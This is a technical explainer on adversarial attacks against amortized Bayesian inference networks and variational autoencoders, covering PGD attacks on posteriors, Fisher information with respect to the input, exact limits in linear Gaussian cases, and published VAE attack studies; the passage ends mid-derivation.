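# Adversarial inputs to amortized Bayesian inference networks

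## What does an amortized inference network do, and what counts as an attack on it?

Bayesian inference uses Bayes' rule to work out what observations imply about quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the masses of two merging black holes. The result is a posterior, the probability distribution over those quantities given the observations. Computing a posterior is often slow, so researchers now train neural networks to output an approximate one directly. This is called "amortized" inference because the computation used for training is done once and spread over every later use. Such networks are used in astrophysics and neuroscience, and the same idea underlies the proposed "scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would answer questions by approximating a posterior. Like other neural networks, they can produce a very different output when the input is changed in a small, carefully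 chosen way. A search for such a change is called an adversarial attack.

### Computing a posterior, or training a network to output it

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, introduce the subject with a thrown ball. Someone throws it with a fixed force at an unknown angle θ, a tailwind of random strength pushes it along, and someone else measures the distance x with a little error. The prior p(θ) describes which angles are plausible before anyone measures anything; here it is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The likelihood p(x|θ) is the probability of each distance given an angle. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

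p(θ|x) ∝ p(x|θ) p(θ)

For a measured distance of 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks because a flat throw and a steep throw can both land there, but a throw at an angle in between would not.

The classical tool for harder cases is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm starts at some value of θ, proposes another, and moves or stays with a probability that depends on the ratio of prior times likelihood at the two values. After enough steps, the visited values form a sample from the posterior. Each step requires evaluating the likelihood again, and each new observation requires a new run. Many scientific simulators can generate data but have no formula for the likelihood, so standard MCMC can't be used with them.

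Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2* that a converged MCMC sampler, by construction, returns the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. A trained network's output can deviate from that posterior when real data differ from its training data, and may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

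The network's advantage is speed. In the ball example, Deistler and colleagues draw 1,000 angles from the prior, simulate one throw for each, and train a network on the 1,000 pairs of angle and distance. Inference for distances of 13, 15 and 16 metres then takes one forward pass each. In general, such a network can produce posterior samples in milliseconds, while methods that run MCMC on top of a trained network can take seconds or minutes.

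### Two kinds of network and their losses

*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) sorts the field into neural posterior estimation, amortized variational inference (the family that includes the variational autoencoder), and neural samplers, which reshape a difficult posterior so that standard sampling works on it. The attacks of interest here concern the first two. Both train on objectives built from the KL divergence:

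KL(p || q) = the average, over draws from p, of log p − log q

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For two normal distributions of equal width whose centres lie d standard deviations apart, it equals d²/2, so a gap of three standard deviations gives 4.5 nats. Swapping the two distributions can change its value.

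Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder takes a data point x, say an image, and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over hidden variables z. Its decoder takes a value of z and outputs a distribution over images. Nobody supplies the true z, so the two networks train together on the evidence lower bound:

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

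The expectation is over draws of z from the encoder's output. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild x from those draws, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. The name comes from the identity log p(x) = L(x) + KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x)), where log p(x) is the log "evidence" and the KL term is the gap between the encoder's output and the exact posterior. With the decoder fixed, raising L narrows this gap. In practice the gap rarely closes fully, because Kingma and Welling's encoder can output only Gaussians without correlations between the hidden variables, and the exact posterior may not have that shape.

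A neural posterior estimator (NPE) has no decoder to train, because the scientist already has a simulator. The training method goes back to *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (Papamakarios and Murray, 2016). Each training pair is made by drawing θ from the prior and simulating x, and the network q(θ|x) is trained to minimize the average of −log q(θ|x) over the pairs. This loss is high when the network gives low density to the parameters that produced the data. Papamakarios and Murray proved that, with unlimited pairs and a flexible enough network, the loss reaches its minimum exactly when q is the true posterior. Their network output a mixture of Gaussians. A common choice now is a normalizing flow, which passes draws from a simple Gaussian through a series of invertible transformations and can represent shapes such as the ball's two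 peaks.

That guarantee holds only for x in the support of p(x), meaning the data that the prior and simulator together can generate, as Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) state in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*. Up to a constant, the loss is the average of KL(p(θ|x) || q(θ|x)) over the x that the simulator produces, so the network's output outside the support does not affect the loss. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states the same condition for its own networks, and Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, give it as the reason NPE is vulnerable when observations deviate from the training distribution. According to Deistler and colleagues, networks behave erratically on such observations. If a gust carries the ball farther than any simulated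 throw, for example, the output need not be very wide or resemble the posterior for the longest simulated throw.

Even inside the support, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training data. Many simulators add Gaussian noise to their output, which gives every possible x positive density, so the guarantee formally covers every x. But a real training set of, say, 100,000 simulations contains nothing from most of that space.

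### The attack as an optimization problem

An attacker starts from a real observation x and looks for a perturbation δ that changes the network's answer as much as possible. Gloeckler and colleagues write this as

maximize KL(q(θ|x) || q(θ|x+δ)) over δ, subject to ||δ|| ≤ ε

Here q(θ|x) is the clean posterior, q(θ|x+δ) is the attacked posterior, and ε is the perturbation size, which is the length of δ over the whole input vector in multiples of the typical standard deviation of the simulated data. This makes the perturbation budgets smaller than they look. One task uses 784-pixel images with observation noise of 0.05 on each pixel, so the noise vector has a typical length of about 1.4 (0.05 times the square root of 784). A budget of ε = 1 allows a perturbation of length 0.25, less than a fifth of the ordinary noise.

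The order of the two posteriors in the objective also affects what the attacker finds. Widening a bell curve tenfold without moving its centre gives a divergence from the original of about 1.8 nats, while narrowing it tenfold gives about 47 nats. An attacker who maximizes this divergence therefore gains little by widening the network's posterior and much more by making it narrow and in the wrong place.

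The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it for image classifiers. Despite the word "descent" in the name, the attacker uses the gradient to increase an objective. Applied to a posterior, PGD works as follows.

1. Choose a random δ inside the allowed ball of radius ε.
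2. Feed x+δ to the network, keep the weights frozen, and compute the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to δ.
3. Move δ a small step in the direction that raises the divergence.
4. If δ has left the ball, move it to the nearest point inside. For an ordinary Euclidean ball that means shrinking δ to length ε.
5. Repeat from step 2, then perhaps restart from other random points and keep the best result.

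The search starts at a random δ because it would have no direction to follow from δ = 0. There the two posteriors are identical and the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the exact gradient is also zero.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that an older method, which takes a single large step, underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. The evidence on how close PGD comes to the worst case is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments used classifiers and don't rule out isolated worse inputs that gradients do not reach. An attack proves that a bad input exists if it finds one, but proves little if it fails.

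Gloeckler and colleagues take 200 steps per attack and clamp the perturbed values to the range found in their test data, to try to stay inside the support. But clamping limits each value separately, so every pixel can have a normal brightness while the image as a whole is still one the simulator would practically never produce.

In step 2, if the network outputs a Gaussian, the KL divergence has a closed formula and its gradient is easy to compute. A normalizing flow has no such formula, so the attacker has to estimate the divergence by Monte Carlo, drawing values of θ from the clean posterior and averaging log q(θ|x) − log q(θ|x+δ) over them. Gloeckler and colleagues use five draws per step and 256 to score the finished attack. Because the draws come from the clean posterior, they do not depend on δ, and the attacker can differentiate the log densities directly. If the arguments of the divergence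 are reversed, or if any other objective averages over the attacked posterior, the draws change with δ.

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, compared two ways of estimating gradients through random draws. The score-function estimator weights each draw by the gradient of its log probability. It is widely applicable but very noisy. The reparameterization estimator rewrites each draw as a smooth function of the input perturbation δ and fixed random noise (for a Gaussian, the mean plus the noise times the standard deviation), then differentiates through that function. The reparameterization estimator produced stronger attacks.

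### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The objective above is untargeted, meaning that any large change in the output counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the output in advance. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, set up both for VAEs, calling them "unsupervised" and "supervised". Their targeted attack takes a reference image and a target image and minimizes a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the encoder's outputs for the perturbed reference and for the target. If the attack succeeds, the perturbed image still looks like the reference, but the decoder produces something resembling the target. For the untargeted attack, they use the fact that the encoder is roughly linear for small δ and look for the input direction that its linear approximation stretches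 most. A targeted attack is more useful to someone who wants a particular false conclusion, but it is harder to achieve because the chosen output has to be reachable within the budget.

All of these methods need gradients, which require access to the network's weights. This is called the white-box setting, and *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) states it as an assumption for attacks on VAEs. A black-box attacker sees at most the network's answers and has two main options. One is to build a similar network, attack that, and hope the perturbation transfers. The other is to estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the answer changes. For a 784-pixel image, this takes several hundred queries per step, which is feasible when amortized inference returns each answer in milliseconds.

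Hiding the weights gives some protection. The CIFAR10 image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against white-box attackers and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. Still, white-box results are the right ones for judging whether bad inputs exist at all.

### When is a posterior wrong?

Changing a few pixels invisibly in a picture of a dog leaves the correct label unchanged, so any other label is an error, but changing the data given to an inference network can change the correct posterior. For example, suppose θ has a standard normal prior and is measured once with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. If the measurement shifts by 0.2, the KL divergence between the old and new exact posteriors is about 2 nats. A large divergence between the network's clean and attacked posteriors therefore shows that the network is sensitive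 to the change, but is not enough to show that it is wrong.

What counts as an attack also depends on which feature of the distribution matters, since a posterior can keep its mean while its spread collapses. Dang-Nhu and colleagues, who attacked forecasts of stock prices and electricity consumption, have the attacker choose a statistic of the output and a target value for it. Gloeckler and colleagues also tried reversing the KL divergence, using a different distance between distributions, and lowering the density at the true parameters. The last is closest to the everyday meaning of "wrong", but it requires the true parameters, which an attacker knows only for simulated data.

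The most direct test is to run MCMC on the altered input and compare the result with the network's posterior. This works when the likelihood is available, and Gloeckler and colleagues did it for some of their tasks. When the likelihood is unavailable, we have to rely on two indirect checks.

Coverage measures how often regions of the network's posterior contain the true parameters. For each of many simulated observations, researchers find the smallest region that holds 90% of the posterior and check whether it contains the parameters that generated the data. If the network is well calibrated, it does so 90% of the time. To test an attack, they keep the true parameters and swap in the altered data. Coverage far below 90% then means that the network assigns high probability to the wrong parameter values. However, coverage is an average, so errors at different observations can cancel. Deistler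 and colleagues also note that a network that always returns the prior has perfect coverage, even though it has learned nothing from the data. Finally, even the exact posterior is guaranteed to have correct coverage only when the data come from the simulator. Crafted data do not, so some of the coverage lost under attack may not be due to errors in the network.

A posterior predictive check tests a single answer by running the simulator on parameters drawn from the network's posterior and comparing the results with the data the network received. In Gloeckler and colleagues' neuron example, the simulated voltage traces showed two spikes where both the original and the altered recording had one. That is good evidence of a broken network, since an exact posterior should explain the altered data about as well as the model allows. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the network is working.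 If the ball lands at 13 metres and the network returns only the flat-throw peak, every simulated throw will land close to 13 metres, so the network will pass even though its posterior omits the steep throw.

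## How can a network with a near-perfect training score still be attacked?

The training score of an amortized inference network is an average over the inputs that its simulator produces. An attacker needs only one input that the network gets wrong, and can search among inputs that the simulator almost never produces. A network can therefore score almost perfectly and still give badly wrong answers to inputs very close to its training data.

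Some of the change that an attack causes may be correct, though, because the altered data may really support a different conclusion. Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, separate the correct part from the error with the triangle inequality. With p for the exact posterior and q for the network's, it reads

D(p(θ|x), q(θ|x+δ)) ≤ D(p(θ|x), p(θ|x+δ)) + D(p(θ|x+δ), q(θ|x+δ))

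D is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it obeys the triangle inequality. The first term on the right of the ≤ sign is how far the exact posterior moves, which would remain even with a perfect network. The second term is the network's error on the altered input.

How much each contributes depends on the task. In one of Gloeckler and colleagues' tasks, the network infers three hidden numbers from a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. When they ran MCMC on attacked images, the exact posterior hardly moved, even at ε = 2, their largest budget, while the network's posterior ended up far from it. In another task, where the network infers the rates of infection and recovery from the course of an epidemic, attacks with ε = 0.2 moved the exact posterior a long way. This is probably because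 the simulator's noise is proportional to the number of infections, so it is tiny when there are few. Raising a count from 0.001 to 0.01 is a very small change in absolute terms but more than eleven standard deviations of the noise.

Gloeckler and colleagues also compared the network's posterior with MCMC's on 100 pairs of clean and attacked inputs. The two agreed fairly well on clean inputs and much less well on attacked ones. On the epidemic task, the network's posteriors for attacked inputs often looked arbitrary, so its output changed both because the true posterior had moved and because the network made large errors.

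### How far can the exact posterior move?

Exact posteriors usually change continuously with the data. If they often jumped after tiny changes, no network could be both accurate and robust. Latz (2019) proved this continuity in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, reissued in 2023 as *Bayesian Inverse Problems Are Usually Well-Posed*. The theorem requires a likelihood that is positive for every possible dataset, changes continuously with the data, and is bounded by a function of the parameters whose average over the prior is finite. The change in the posterior is measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

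Any problem with finitely many measurements and ordinary Gaussian noise meets these conditions, with any prior and almost any simulator. The simulator can be a black box whose output jumps as θ varies, because for each fixed θ the noise spreads the data in a smooth bell curve.

The posterior is not always continuous in the data. If the likelihood uses the measurement rounded down to a whole number, the posterior jumps whenever the measurement crosses a whole number. Even a continuous posterior can change arbitrarily fast. Latz gives the example of data y = (θ + noise)³, with a standard normal prior and standard normal noise. The posterior mean is half the cube root of y, so moving y from 0 to 0.001 moves the mean by 0.05, which is fifty times as far. This ratio grows without limit as the step from 0 shrinks. Most of the attacks here try to maximize the KL divergence, and continuity in that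 divergence requires a further condition on the log-likelihood that is much harder to satisfy.

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, did find a speed limit. For likelihoods scaled so that they never exceed 1,

KL(p(θ|x) || p(θ|x+δ)) ≤ (2/Z) × C

Here C is the absolute change in the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior. Z is the smaller of the two datasets' evidence values, where the evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Z is small when only a small part of the prior fits the data well, so the bound loosens as data become more informative. Sprungk argued that this reflects real sensitivity, since two very narrow posteriors hardly overlap once their centres differ slightly. Cvetković and Lie (2025) added lower bounds in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*. These show that sensitivity to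 changes in the log-likelihood or the prior generally grows as the evidence falls towards zero, whereas Sprungk's bounds had shown only that it can.

The earlier example of a single noisy measurement of θ shows this. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, shifting the measurement by 0.1 moves the exact posterior by about 0.5 nats. With a better instrument, whose noise has standard deviation 0.01, the same shift correctly moves it by about 50 nats. Sprungk's bound does little to distinguish a correct response from an error, because for the noisier instrument it is about 160 nats, more than 300 times the true movement.

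These stability results also apply only to small changes. For large changes, *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves that a posterior computed from a learned likelihood is not robust to outliers.

### The Fisher information with respect to the input

A tighter measure is available for any particular posterior, exact or learned. Take the gradient of log q(θ|x) with respect to the input x and call it g. It shows how the log density at one value of θ responds as each input value changes. The Fisher information with respect to the input is the matrix

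I = E[g gᵀ]

where the average is over θ drawn from q(θ|x). Statisticians more often use the name for a matrix built from derivatives with respect to a distribution's parameters. Here the derivatives are with respect to the data.

The matrix gives the divergence caused by a small perturbation. By definition,

KL(q(θ|x) || q(θ|x+δ)) = −E[log q(θ|x+δ) − log q(θ|x)]

Expanding the difference to second order in δ gives

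KL ≈ −δᵀE[g] − ½ δᵀE[H]δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log q(θ|x) with respect to x. The density q(θ|x) integrates to 1 for every x, so any increase at some values of θ comes with an equal decrease at others. That makes the average of g zero. Differentiating the same identity a second time gives E[H] = −I, and what remains is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ I δ

The divergence thus grows with the square of the perturbation's length, at a rate that depends on its direction. The eigenvectors of I are perpendicular directions, and a step of length ε along one with eigenvalue λ produces a divergence of about ½ λ ε² nats. The worst small perturbation lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax. For a Gaussian posterior of fixed width, the mean moves by √λ posterior standard deviations per unit of input change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Gloeckler and colleagues also use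 the matrix to penalize sensitivity during training.

Attack budgets can be too large for a second-order approximation to be accurate, so ½ λmax ε² is generally only an estimate of what an attacker can achieve. A network can have low Fisher information at x even if its output changes abruptly a short distance away.

### A case where the exact limit is known

If the simulator is linear and everything in it is Gaussian, the approximation becomes an equality. Gloeckler and colleagues take a prior θ ~ N(μ₀, Σ₀) and data x ~ N(Aθ + b, Λ). The exact posterior then has a covariance Σp that does not depend on x. A perturbation δ changes only its mean, by Σp Aᵀ Λ⁻¹ δ. Putting this into the formula for the divergence between two Gaussians gives

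KL = ½ δᵀ (Λ⁻¹ A Σp Aᵀ Λ⁻¹) δ

The matrix in brackets is the exact posterior's Fisher information with respect to the input. The worst perturbation of length at most ε is therefore ε times the unit eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, and the exact posterior moves by at most ½ λmax ε².

The linear benchmark has ten parameters and ten measurements. Each measurement is one parameter times a fixed random factor, plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. The worst attack on the exact posterior puts the whole budget into the measurement with the largest factor, and λmax is just under 100. Over the range of budgets tested, the limit on how far the exact posterior can move therefore rises from about half a nat to more than 200 nats. At the largest budget, an attack could move even a perfect network's answer by 200 nats, so a shift of that size does not by itself show a flaw in the network.

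Gloeckler and colleagues attacked five types of network on this task, ranging from simple Gaussians to normalizing flows, after training them on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 simulations. With 1,000 simulations, attacks shifted the outputs of some networks by orders of magnitude more than the exact limit. The shifts shrank towards the limit with more simulations, and most were close to it at 100,000. The outputs of the Gaussian mixtures and the neural spline flows shifted less than those of the other networks, but the researchers could not tell whether these two types were too smooth or the attack on them was too weak.

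More training data largely solves the problem on this task. The task is a favourable case because the noise spreads the training data by at least 0.1 in every direction, and there are only ten directions to cover.

### A flaw that the training score barely registers

A made-up example with two inputs shows what can happen when the data hardly vary in some direction. The parameter θ has a standard normal prior. The input x1 is θ plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. The input x2 is unrelated to θ and has standard deviation 0.001, like the reading of a sensor in a room kept at constant temperature. The exact posterior has mean 0.990·x1 and variance 0.0099, whatever the value of x2.

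Now suppose that a trained network has the right variance but returns the mean 0.990·x1 + 10·x2. On a typical training input, x2 is about 0.001 from zero, so the mean is off by 0.01, a tenth of a posterior standard deviation. The average cost is

(10 × 0.001)² / (2 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.005 nats

Gloeckler and colleagues used 512 held-out simulations to decide when to stop training. A set of that size would estimate the average loss here with a standard error of about 0.03 nats, so it would not reveal a flaw that raises the loss by 0.005 nats.

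An attacker who moves x2 by 0.1 shifts the network's mean by 1, which is about 10 posterior standard deviations, or 50 nats. The exact posterior does not move, so the whole shift is network error. If the attacker moves x1 by 0.1 instead, the network's posterior correctly shifts by about 0.5 nats, as the exact posterior does. The Fisher information reflects this difference. Its largest eigenvalue is about 99 for the exact posterior and about 10,200 for the network, and the network's top eigenvector points almost exactly along x2.

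The coefficient of 10 may look contrived, but it is about what chance would produce in a small training set. Suppose that someone fits the mean by ordinary linear regression on N simulations, and let s be the standard deviation of the irrelevant input. The typical error in that input's coefficient is the posterior standard deviation divided by s√N. With s = 0.001 and N = 100, this gives 10. Two consequences follow:

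- The error adds about 1/(2N) nats to the average loss, whatever the value of s.
- A perturbation of length ε along that input moves the answer by about ε²/(2Ns²) nats.

Making the input vary ten times less leaves the training score unchanged but makes the attack a hundred times stronger. Average loss barely constrains a network's behavior in directions where its training data hardly vary, because mistakes there add almost nothing to the loss until someone moves the input in those directions.

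Increasing the number of simulations to N = 100,000 reduces the coefficient error to about 0.3, and the same attack then moves the answer by only 0.05 nats. But real data can have many irrelevant directions, and an attacker can use all of them together. With 1,000 irrelevant inputs and 100,000 simulations, the coefficient errors together again add about 0.005 nats to the average loss. A perturbation of total length 0.1, spread over those inputs in proportion to their coefficient errors, again moves the answer by about 50 nats. Random noise of the same length in those inputs would move it by about 0.05 nats on average, so a test with random noise would make the network look safe.

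The same reasoning should apply to neural networks as to linear regression, because their loss is also an average over the training distribution. However, a network's behavior in these directions also depends on its initialization and how long it trains.

Altekrüger and colleagues worked out what a low average error does guarantee at a single input. Suppose the average Wasserstein error over simulated inputs is at most η. If the error were large everywhere in a small ball around x, it would push up the average, by an amount that depends on how much probability the ball contains. So at least one point in the ball must have a small error. If neither the exact posterior nor the network can change faster than some fixed rate, the error at x itself must be small too. The resulting bound has the form

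error at x ≤ constant × η^(1/(n+1))

where n is the number of input values.

This bound guarantees that if the average error falls to zero while the network's maximum rate of change stays bounded, the network becomes correct at every input where the simulator has positive density. At finite accuracy, the bound is much less useful. An average error of one millionth makes the last factor 0.001 with one input value, but 0.98 with 784 pixels. The constant also depends on the network's maximum rate of change, which is what goes wrong in the two-input example, and the bound becomes useless as the simulator's density at x approaches zero. The density at x2 = 0.1 is more than 10^2000 times lower than at x2 = 0. Altekrüger and colleagues note that the bound is worst-case and not always practical.

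### Are attacked inputs simply off-distribution?

One could object that x2 = 0.1 is not a valid input. It is a hundred standard deviations from the mean of x2, and a network can't be expected to be accurate outside the range it was trained on.

That describes the example correctly, but it doesn't make the network's answer any better. The assumed model still implies a definite posterior at x2 = 0.1, and MCMC would return it. The perturbation is also small by the usual measure. Gloeckler and colleagues scale ε by the average standard deviation of all the inputs, so moving x2 by 0.1 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.2, near the bottom of the range they tested. A single budget for all inputs therefore lets an attacker move the ones that hardly vary far outside their usual range.

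Gloeckler and colleagues also looked at which observations were easiest to attack. On the epidemic task, they took the inputs whose posteriors changed most under attack and plotted the parameters that had generated the clean versions. Some of these parameters lay in the tails of the prior, where training data are scarce, but others lay in regions with plenty of training data. So even an ordinary observation can have a damaging perturbation nearby. The vulnerable regions also differed between types of network, with some overlap between similar types. However, the plot shows only where the attacks started, and an attack that starts from an ordinary epidemic can end at one the simulator would never produce. Some attacks on this task did, including one that made infections rise again after they had almost reached zero.

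In the digit task at ε = 1, the perturbation is five times as long as the standard deviation of the noise on a single pixel. By a rough calculation, this lowers the log density of the noise by about 12.5 nats on average. Ordinary noise already makes this log density vary between images with a standard deviation of about 20 nats, so by this measure many untouched images are more unusual than a typical attacked one. Even so, Gloeckler and colleagues found that attacks on this task changed the network's posterior by orders of magnitude more than random perturbations of the same length.

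However, the attacker has moved the image by five standard deviations of the noise along one chosen direction. The noise would be unlikely to push even one of 100,000 simulated images that far in that direction. Because the image's overall density is still ordinary, someone screening inputs would have to know which direction to check, and Gloeckler and colleagues found that the attacks differed greatly from one network to another.

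## How are variational autoencoders attacked, and which training changes protect them?

An attacker can target either a VAE's encoder distribution q(z|x) or its reconstruction, the image that the decoder builds from a draw of z. Most attacks target the reconstruction, where the damage is easy to see. The encoder's distribution matters more for inference because it is the VAE's approximate posterior. An attack can change one of these outputs greatly and the other only slightly.

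### The first attacks, 2016 to 2018

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make an autoencoder rebuild a completely different image from the one it received. They began with the obvious method, a search for a perturbation that brings the reconstruction close to a target image. This only blurred the reconstruction. They then aimed at the encoder's output instead:

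minimize KL(q(z|x+δ) || q(z|x_t)) + C ||δ|| over δ

Here x_t is the target image, and C sets how heavily the search penalizes distortion. This method became known as the latent attack, after "latent variables", another name for z. A VAE attack has no obvious threshold for success, so for each of 25 pairs of images they tried 100 values of C, from about one millionth to about one million. They then plotted how much the input had changed against how close the reconstruction came to the target.

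The experiments used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. Perturbations as small as those that fool image classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. Getting a reconstruction very close to the target required heavy distortion, and between these extremes, each gain for the attacker required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. Tuning C by hand still produced cases where the input resembled the original and the output approached the target. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, which output a single code instead of a distribution.

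Part of the contrast with classifiers comes from how people measure success. As the distortion grows, a classifier's probability for the wrong class jumps suddenly. When Tabacof and colleagues looked instead at the raw scores that the last layer converts into probabilities, they found no jump, only the same steady trade-off as in autoencoders. An attack on a classifier succeeds once one score overtakes another, while a targeted attack on a VAE has to make a whole image match the target. The finding that autoencoders are harder to attack therefore applies mostly to targeted attacks, and a posterior can still be badly wrong without matching anything the attacker chose in advance.

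Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, supplied a motive. Two people save bandwidth by sharing a VAE, so that one sends only the code z and the other decodes it. An attacker who gets the sender to pick a doctored picture of a kitten could make the receiver see a request for money. Kos and colleagues mostly attacked VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained with an extra network that pushes the decoder towards realistic images, and compared three methods:

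- The classifier attack trains a classifier on the codes and then fools it.
- The latent attack moves the encoder's mean towards the target's mean.
- The output attack moves the reconstruction towards the target's reconstruction.

On MNIST, the classifier attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 0%, but many of the perturbed digits did not decode to the target digit. Fooling a classifier that reads the latent code is evidently easier than moving the code to where the target lies. The latent and output attacks did equally well on MNIST. On SVHN, with a single image as the target, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced a convincing zero, compared with about 5 of 100 output attacks. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the output attack did slightly better. The output attack, which had failed for Tabacof and colleagues, could therefore work, but not reliably.

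These perturbations were not tiny. On MNIST, those from the latent attack had an average length of 2.96, or about a tenth of the brightness range per pixel. Random noise of the same size did not change the reconstructions significantly, so the direction of the perturbations mattered as well as their length. But of twelve perturbed house numbers that Kos and colleagues inspected, two now looked like the target digit, and two more could be read as either digit. For these four images, the exact posterior might well have changed too.

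*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) measures resistance by the area under the curve in the earlier trade-off plots, scaled so that values near 100 mean strong resistance. The scores are averaged over 20 image pairs from each of the three datasets. Against the latent attack, a plain VAE scored 25, while DRAW, a recurrent VAE that generates an image in 16 steps and attends to one part at a time, scored 95.

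DRAW's advantage shrank when Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues switched from the latent attack to the output attack. Its score fell to 47. With the attention mechanism disabled, it fell from 75 to 26, about the same as the plain VAE's 27. Much of DRAW's apparent strength was therefore resistance to the latent attack, and testing with that attack alone would have badly overstated it. The researchers still concluded that no attack reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

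### Untargeted attacks and deeper models

Kuzina and colleagues weakened that conclusion in 2021. They measured the symmetric KL divergence between the encoder's outputs for the original and perturbed images. They also used a standard index of how similar two images look to a person, where 1 means identical. A good attack makes the reconstructions dissimilar while keeping the inputs similar.

NVAE is a VAE with many layers of hidden variables. A targeted attack on an NVAE trained on CelebA worked best when aimed only at the top layers, which control an image's overall features. When it was aimed at just the top layer, the perturbed faces had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but their reconstructions had a similarity of only 0.25 to the originals' reconstructions and 0.51 to the targets'. The reconstructions took on the target's hairstyle, smile and face direction, but did not match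 it in detail. The attack was less effective on both counts when it covered the top eight layers.

Kuzina and colleagues ran their untargeted attack six times per image, because different starting points led to different perturbations. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021) proposed a "maximum damage" attack, which moves the reconstruction as far as possible from the clean one. They also found that most of the damage came through the encoder's mean rather than its standard deviation.

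### Which attacks target a posterior?

These methods measure success in different quantities, and only some of them treat the encoder's output as a probability distribution.

| Attack | What the search changes | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Tabacof and colleagues; Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, latent | KL divergence to the target's distribution | Posterior |
| Kuzina and colleagues, targeted | Symmetric KL divergence to the target's distribution | Posterior |
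| Kos and colleagues, latent | Distance from the encoder's mean to the target's mean | Compressed code |
| Kuzina and colleagues, untargeted | Shift of the encoder's mean | Compressed code |
| Kos and colleagues; Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, output | Difference between the reconstruction and the target | Reconstruction |
| Camuto and colleagues, maximum damage | Distance from the clean reconstruction | Reconstruction |

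The difference matters because the same shift in the mean is far larger in nats when the posterior is narrow, as in the earlier example of the more precise instrument.

A VAE's decoder can be used to check whether a shifted posterior is wrong, which the size of the shift in nats doesn't show. The exact posterior gives more weight to values of z whose reconstructions resemble the input. If a perturbed image lies at a distance of 3 from the original's reconstruction and 10 from the target's, and the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise with variance 1, the image's log-likelihood is (10² − 3²)/2 = 45.5 nats higher under the original's code than under the target's. Ordinary differences in the prior are too small to offset that, so an encoder that returns the target's code is wrong by the standard of its own decoder. This argument requires the perturbed image to stay closer to the original, so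 it fails for the house numbers that had come to look like zeros.

### Why small changes in an image move the code so far

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, trace the weakness to encoders that add too little noise. If the encoder gives each training image an almost exact code, the decoder can learn something like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images. Training then doesn't force similar images to have similar codes, and it leaves large gaps between the codes in use, where the decoder has had no training. An attacker can move a code into a gap, or across one into the region that decodes to another image. Adding more noise counters this because it forces the decoder to produce similar images from nearby codes.

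The Fisher information from the previous section gives a more precise version. Let J be the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its mean with respect to each pixel, and let Σ be the covariance of its output. If Σ hardly changes with the input, the divergence caused by a small perturbation is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ (Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J) δ

A large Jacobian makes the mean move further, and a small variance increases the effect of each unit of movement. The bracketed matrix is the Fisher information with respect to the input. The penalty that Gloeckler and colleagues designed for neural posterior estimators directly reduces this information.

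Camuto and colleagues derived a similar relationship for reconstructions. Because an encoder's output is random, even an unchanged image produces varying reconstructions. They call a VAE "r-robust" to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to land within a distance r of the clean one, where the clean one comes from the encoder's mean. The margin R is the perturbation length below which this holds in every direction. For small perturbations,

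R ≥ σ_min × Φ⁻¹(p) / ||J||

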